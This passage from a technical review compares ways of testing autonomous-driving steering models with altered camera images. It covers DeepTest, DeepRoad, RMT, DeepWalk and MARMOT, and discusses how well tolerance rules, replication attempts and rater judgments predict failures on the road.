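Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) came closest to testing the approach behind DeepTest and DeepRoad, in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained a steering model for a Volkswagen Passat and applied 41 kinds of image alteration, each at five levels of severity. First they altered a 128-second recording and measured how much the model's predictions differed from those for the unaltered images, as DeepRoad does. Then they altered the live camera images while the model steered the car along a city street at 20 km/h.

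| Alteration | Average squared shift on the recording | Result on the road at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Steering too erratic to start |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route |
| Blur, as if through textured glass | 0.23 | Steered too sharply and failed |
| Snow | 0.21 | Completed the route |
| Filter that keeps only fine detail | 0.10 | Collided near the end of the route |

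The worst alteration on the recording was also among the worst on the road, but the recording's ranking of the other alterations is not a reliable guide to their effect on the road. Raindrops shifted the predictions far more than the glass blur did, yet only the blur made the car fail. The two artificial snow effects had opposite results, so a tester's choice between them could decide whether the model appears to handle snow.

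A large shift in the steering prediction for one image is poor evidence that the car would fail. On the recording, nearly every alteration shifted at least one prediction by more than 60 degrees at the steering wheel, which DeepRoad would count as a violation even at its widest bound of 40 degrees. Yet the car completed the route at the highest severity with more than half of the alterations that the team tried on the road.

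The results list only one outcome for each alteration and severity, so chance may explain some of the mismatches. The team also could not drive with its rain or fog effects, the two kinds of weather that DeepTest adds, because the car's computer took too long to generate them.

Simulated cars can often tolerate altered images too. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports that lane-keeping models completed every run in two simulators when the images were unaltered. With a common type of random noise added to the images, they completed 86% of their runs in one simulator and 98% in the other.

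### Newer driving systems

Recent systems usually plan a path instead of a single steering angle, but their errors on recorded data still don't fully show how well they drive. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five systems. VAD had the smallest errors on recordings, but UniAD drove best in simulation, where it completed 47% of its trips. The same system did worst on both tests.

Better scoring makes results on recorded data a better guide to driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight systems on NAVSIM, which uses recorded data, and Bench2Drive, which uses a simulator. NAVSIM's score covers collisions, progress and other aspects of the planned path. The systems' rankings on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.90, though some systems changed places. According to the paper, earlier research had found no reliable correlation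 when the score was simply the distance between the planned path and the human's path. Eight systems are too few to measure the relationship precisely, but the result suggests that the choice of error measure causes much of the mismatch between scores on recorded data and driving performance.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that comparing a system with one human driver is also a weak test because a different maneuver may be just as good. DeepTest's rule has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because an image has no single correct steering angle.

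### The case for testing single images

Tests on single images are still useful because they are fast and need neither a car nor a simulator. DeepTest could run a model on 70,000 altered images, whereas one of Ul Haq and colleagues' simulated scenarios could take 20 to 30 minutes on a powerful desktop computer. Recorded images also show real roads, traffic and light, which simulators reproduce imperfectly.

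*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares this kind of testing to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program before running the whole. It describes such tests as useful for finding badly trained models, but not for predicting how a car will drive on the road. A model that steers the wrong way in light fog has a fault worth investigating, even if the car would have recovered.

Altered images can also help repair a model. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained their model further on a mixture of original and altered images, and it then drove better in real rain and glare, and no worse in normal conditions.

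A developer could use the test on recordings to decide which alterations to try in a simulator. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes a tool that can apply the same alterations to recordings and to a simulator's camera images. The developer should also try some alterations that cause only small errors on recordings, because choosing only those with the largest errors would have left out the fine-detail filter that made the Volkswagen collide.

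Recorded images may be enough to test some systems. Ul Haq and colleagues give the example of a network that only warns the driver. Its predictions don't move the car, so its errors can't build up along the road.

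## What did later studies find when they reran or compared the tools?

A brief search found no published study that repeated DeepTest's failure counts across values of λ or DeepRoad's across its four error bounds. The closest comparisons used different models, images and rules for counting failures, so they can neither confirm nor refute the original numbers. In the best documented comparison, the number of violations depended far more on the steering model than on the tool.

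### No rerun of either table

Researchers in this field have repeated each other's experiments, but neither of the two replications described here covers the failure counts from DeepTest or DeepRoad. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeats a study of neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network a set of test inputs activates. DeepTest's guided search uses this kind of measure to choose its images. The original study, by Yan and colleagues, found that searching for higher coverage exposed defects less effectively than a method that uses the network's gradients, which indicate how small changes to an input affect the output. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeats and extends an experiment on testing a system while it drives.

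Later researchers have reused the contest models more than the failure counts. Ul Haq and colleagues describe Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda as widely used for evaluating testing methods. They cite DeepTest, DeepRoad and a 2019 study by Kim and colleagues, which proposed measuring how surprising a test image is relative to a network's training images. But rerunning the counts would require the same altered images and tolerance rule as well as the same models.

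Repeating DeepTest's table would take only one set of predictions, because changing λ changes only the limit. The rain and fog images would be hard to recreate, though, because the code that added these effects is missing.

### Three ways to add rain

*A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) makes the most direct comparison of DeepTest and DeepRoad. It also presents its own tool, RMT, which lets a tester write a rule in plain English, for example that the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. RMT turns the rule into a metamorphic relation, edits the images and checks the model's predictions.

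The researchers trained three steering models on A2D2, a collection of driving images with detailed labels. One was Epoch, from the Udacity contest. The others were VGG16 and ResNet101, well-known image-recognition networks that the team adapted to predict a steering angle. DeepTest had also tested Epoch, but a copy trained on different images, and DeepRoad had tested none of the three.

The team then added rain to the same 942 test images in three ways. They could not find the code or trained networks that DeepTest and DeepRoad had used for rain, so they built substitutes:

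- **DeepTest:** public code that draws rain with OpenCV, an image-processing library, instead of DeepTest's Photoshop filters.
- **DeepRoad:** a network with DeepRoad's design, which they trained on A2D2.
- **RMT:** UGATIT, another network that translates images from one style to another.

They counted a violation when rain changed the steering prediction by more than a fixed tolerance, probably the 1.39 degrees they give for RMT's other steering rules.

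| Model | DeepTest substitute | DeepRoad substitute | RMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 2 (0.2%) | 11 (1.2%) | 20 (2.1%) |
| VGG16 | 501 (53.2%) | 541 (57.4%) | 546 (58.0%) |
| ResNet101 | 0 | 1 (0.1%) | 2 (0.2%) |

RMT found the most violations for every model, but it exceeded the DeepRoad substitute by only 9, 5 and 1 images. The counts differed much more between models. VGG16 had more than 500 violations with every kind of rain, while ResNet101 never had more than two, even though all three models had an average error of about 2.7 degrees on unaltered images.

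A higher count also doesn't prove that a tool is better at finding faults. An image generator that distorts the road would produce more violations too, and this comparison can't distinguish that effect from better fault-finding.

Deng and colleagues compared rain effects, not tolerance rules. They checked two predictions by the same model against each other and allowed a fixed difference, as DeepRoad does. They did not use DeepTest's human labels, multiplier or transformation filter. DeepTest's tolerance would have been much wider. The most accurate of the three models had an average error of 2.65 degrees, and a model's RMSE is never smaller than its average error. With λ = 5, DeepTest would therefore have allowed even that model an error of at least √5 × 2.65, or 5.9 degrees.

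In another comparison, the team added a pedestrian to the rainy images. VGG16's violations rose from 99 to 301 out of 532 images with the DeepTest substitute, and from 80 to 321 with the DeepRoad substitute. These counts probably concern speed rather than steering, because ResNet101 had no steering violations in DeepTest's rain on the full set of 942 images but has 199 violations in this comparison on 532 of them, before the pedestrian is added. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison of the tools, because RMT can express relations that the older ones can't.

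### How 10 degrees became 1.39

Deng and colleagues wanted a tolerance similar to DeepRoad's narrowest bound of 10 degrees. They assumed that DeepRoad's angles run from −180 to 180 degrees, while theirs run from −25 to 25. They therefore divided 10 by 180/25, or 7.2, and got 1.39 degrees.

This conversion doesn't match the one they used for their labels. A2D2 records the steering-wheel angle, which they divided by 14.4 to get the front-wheel angle. At that ratio, 10 degrees at the steering wheel is 0.69 degrees at the front wheels, and 1.39 degrees at the front wheels is 20 degrees at the steering wheel. Their tolerance is therefore twice as wide as the DeepRoad bound they meant to copy if that bound refers to the steering wheel, and about one-seventh as wide if it refers to the front wheels. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which.

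The team took their ratio from the Udacity data because A2D2 does not provide one. The ratio matches the DeepTest paper's 25-degree scale, which Ul Haq and colleagues also adopted. DeepTest's uncertain interpretation of the labels has therefore spread to studies that do not use its tolerance rule.

Deng and colleagues also repeated two of their steering tests with other tolerances. One removed the lane lines from the road, and the other replaced buildings with trees. Both tests require the steering angle to stay the same. The table shows how often VGG16 failed them.

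| Tolerance, as labeled in the paper | Lane lines removed (476 images) | Buildings replaced with trees (604 images) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.9% | 67.9% |
| 10% | 16.0% | 42.4% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 25.8% |
| 30% | 1.7% | 14.9% |
| 40% | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 5.5% |

The tolerance labels are unclear. The results at 10% are identical to the main results at 1.39 degrees for all three models, so the percentages may stand for 10 to 50 degrees on DeepRoad's scale. The tolerance of 0 can't mean exact equality, because Epoch had no violations at that setting when the lane lines disappeared, and a continuous prediction would almost never stay exactly the same on all 476 images.

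In Deng and colleagues' results, raising the tolerance from 10% to 40% removes 97% of VGG16's steering violations for lane lines and 79% of those for buildings. The drop is similar to the one for Chauffeur and Rwightman in DeepRoad's own results. Deng and colleagues say that a larger tolerance makes little difference to their results, which is true of Epoch and ResNet101 because they had almost no violations to begin with.

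The threshold affects rules about speed just as much, but raising it increases the number of failures instead of reducing it, because these rules require the speed to change. When a pedestrian appeared, ResNet101 broke the rule on 13% of images if any reduction in speed was enough, and on 89% if the speed had to fall by at least 10%.

Rules that require the prediction to change can also reveal a model that hardly reacts to the image. Epoch violated the two steering rules on only 0% and 1.5% of images, but it failed to slow down for 55% of the added pedestrians, 57% of the added speed-limit signs and 93% of the scenes that RMT had changed from day to night. Deng and colleagues suggest that Epoch's simple design makes its predictions conservative, which would help it pass DeepRoad's rule.

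### What did drivers think of the violations?

Deng and colleagues asked 64 people to judge RMT's results. They recruited the raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded three who had driven for less than a year or not at all. The raters saw 345 pairs of original and altered images along with VGG16's predictions. For each pair, they rated from 1 to 7 how real the altered image looked and how reasonable the new prediction was. The researchers did not tell the raters which predictions were violations.

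The ratings don't support the paper's conclusion that the raters consistently regarded violations as potential errors. For most of the rules, the median rating for violations was 6, so the typical rater found the prediction reasonable and disagreed with RMT. Violations scored lower for only two rules, with an average of 5 when day became night and 4 (neutral on this scale) when trees replaced buildings.

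Deng and colleagues also report that, across all the rules, raters judged violations more reasonable on average than predictions that passed. They cite this as support for RMT, although it would count against it, so they may have accidentally reversed the comparison. They do not report what share of the violations the raters accepted as errors.

The sample contained too few violations to support a firm conclusion. Only 6.9% of the sampled images without lane lines, probably about four, were violations. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and plan to correct it in future work. The raters also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement about the predictions averaged 0.37 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

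The images with trees in place of buildings scored lowest for realism, at about 4.7 out of 7. They also account for 256 of VGG16's 332 violations of the two steering rules. Badly drawn trees may have caused some of these violations, and a real row of trees might not have the same effect.

None of the survey images had added rain, so the ratings can't show which of the three rain effects produced the most genuine errors, or whether drivers would accept the violations that DeepTest and DeepRoad originally reported.

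### When new weather damages the scene

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, found that DeepRoad's weather changes can damage the original image, in which case the correct steering angle may change. Their evidence is a set of example pictures with no count of damaged images, so it is unclear whether the problem affects a handful of DeepRoad's violations or most of them.

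The damage may also have been worse in their test than in DeepRoad's. They altered scenes from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, using a trained network that they say was already released. They discuss DeepRoad together with TACTIC, a later tool that also changes the weather with image translation, so it is unclear which tool the network came from. If it was trained on images of other roads, such as those in the Udacity recordings, it could have made more mistakes on unfamiliar city streets.

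Yuan and colleagues' own tool, DeepWalk, deliberately changes the scene. It represents each driving scene as a list of 512 numbers, alters the numbers and turns them back into an image. The new image may show a car of another color, different buildings or a road that bends another way. Because the correct steering angle may change, neither the old human label nor the model's earlier prediction can serve as the reference. Yuan and colleagues instead ran three versions of the Dave steering network on each new image and counted a fault when the predictions did not match.

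By this rule, DeepRoad's method produced 2,375 faults in rain and 2,213 in snow. DeepWalk produced 15,547, or 32,939 when a different measure of network activity guided its search. Each experiment ran for six hours.

DeepWalk's higher count could come from making more images, so these figures do not show that its images are more likely to cause a fault. The Cityscapes set has 2,759 photographs, and if DeepRoad made one rainy version of each, 86% of those versions caused a fault. DeepWalk can keep making new images from the same photographs, and its total number of images isn't reported. The number of unaltered photographs on which the three networks already disagreed isn't reported either.

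The matching rule needs a tolerance, as the older tools did, because three different networks will almost never predict exactly the same angle. The account of the experiment doesn't specify that tolerance. The networks could also agree on a wrong angle, which would hide a fault.

Yuan and colleagues also tested DeepTest's alterations, but on networks that classify objects in photographs. They kept an altered image if its pixels differed from the original by an average squared difference of less than 1,000. DeepTest's own filter compares a steering model's errors instead of pixels. In their setup, 41% of the altered images had pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 255. In one experiment, removing such images cut the number of faults found with DeepTest from 1,020 to 697. Yuan and colleagues note that limiting the pixel values would easily fix this problem.

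Their results are another reason to be cautious about DeepTest's guided search. When DeepTest applied several alterations to one photograph, the object could become hard to recognize. Retraining a classifier on the images that had caused errors lowered its accuracy from 76.2% to 72.2%, probably because some of the altered images no longer fit their old labels. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch successfully, but they used only fog and rain, which change a scene less drastically.

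### What replaced the two rules?

None of these later comparisons used DeepTest's multiplier. Deng and colleagues used a fixed bound, and Ul Haq and colleagues used a fixed limit on the average error. Other researchers have based the tolerance on normal driving or let the tester choose a percentage.

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) uses metamorphic relations to warn of trouble while a vehicle is driving. The system makes an altered copy of each camera image, runs the steering model on both and measures how far the two predictions are from the expected relation. The steering angle should stay the same for a darker or blurred copy, and keep its size but switch direction for a mirror image. The system combines the measurements from the last ten images so that one odd prediction is less likely to set off an alarm.

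The researchers set the alarm level 10% above the highest score they had recorded in seven normal laps. They then tested it on recordings of a small rover following taped lanes around two circuits. In some recordings, the rover left its lane, either because the researchers had altered the camera images, for example with fog or noise, or because they had deliberately trained the steering model badly. The table gives the results for circuit 1 and then circuit 2.

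| Altered copy | Failures caught: altered camera images | Failures caught: badly trained model | Normal laps with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 15%, 33% | 83%, 83% | 0%, 0% |
| More contrast | 6%, 4% | 77%, 77% | 0%, 0% |
| Added noise | 6%, 8% | 83%, 83% | 0%, 0% |
| Blurred | 4%, 12% | 83%, 83% | 0%, 0% |
| Mirror image | 35%, 65% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 10% |

The relations that require the steering angle to stay the same, as DeepTest and DeepRoad do, caught most of the badly trained models but missed most failures caused by altered camera images, possibly because there was less time to detect them. The rover left its lane within about 5 to 7 seconds on average after the researchers began altering the images, whereas the badly trained models kept going for 20 to 40 seconds. The mirror-image relation caught more failures of both kinds.

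All the false alarms occurred on circuit 2, although the laps that set the alarm level came from circuit 1. A tolerance that suits one road may be too strict on another, which is also a risk with DeepTest's baseline.

Ayerdi and colleagues list detection rates at only one alarm level, but they also give a score that covers every possible level. This score is the chance that a random failure gets a higher reading than a random stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a simulator with rain, fog, snow and changing daylight, the blurred-copy test scored only 0.055. With that score, any alarm level that raised false alarms on no more than a tenth of the normal samples would have caught at most about 6% of the failures, so changing the tolerance could not have made the test effective. The mirror-image test scored 0.753 on the same failures.

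Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving*, compared whole simulated drives instead of single images. They ran a driving system through a scenario, changed something such as the weather or a pedestrian, and ran it again. Where the behavior should stay the same, the tester can allow it to differ by a percentage of the original value or by a fixed amount.

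A percentage tolerance makes sense for speed but can fail for steering. On a straight road the original angle is zero, so a 10% tolerance is also zero. If left turns have negative angles, the published formula gives a negative tolerance, which no prediction can satisfy. Using the absolute value of the angle would fix the problem for left turns but not for straight roads.

Their method also subtracts the tolerance from each difference and averages the results, so differences below the tolerance count as negative. Suppose the tolerance is 2 degrees and the two drives match perfectly at nine out of ten moments but differ by 15 degrees at the other. The average is (9 × −2 + 13)/10, or −0.5, so the method does not report a violation. DeepRoad would count the one large difference even with a bound of 10 degrees. Yousefizadeh and colleagues asked experts to assess the violations their search found,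 and the experts judged most of them to be real safety risks.

Researchers can also avoid a tolerance for individual images altogether, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did in their 2026 road test.
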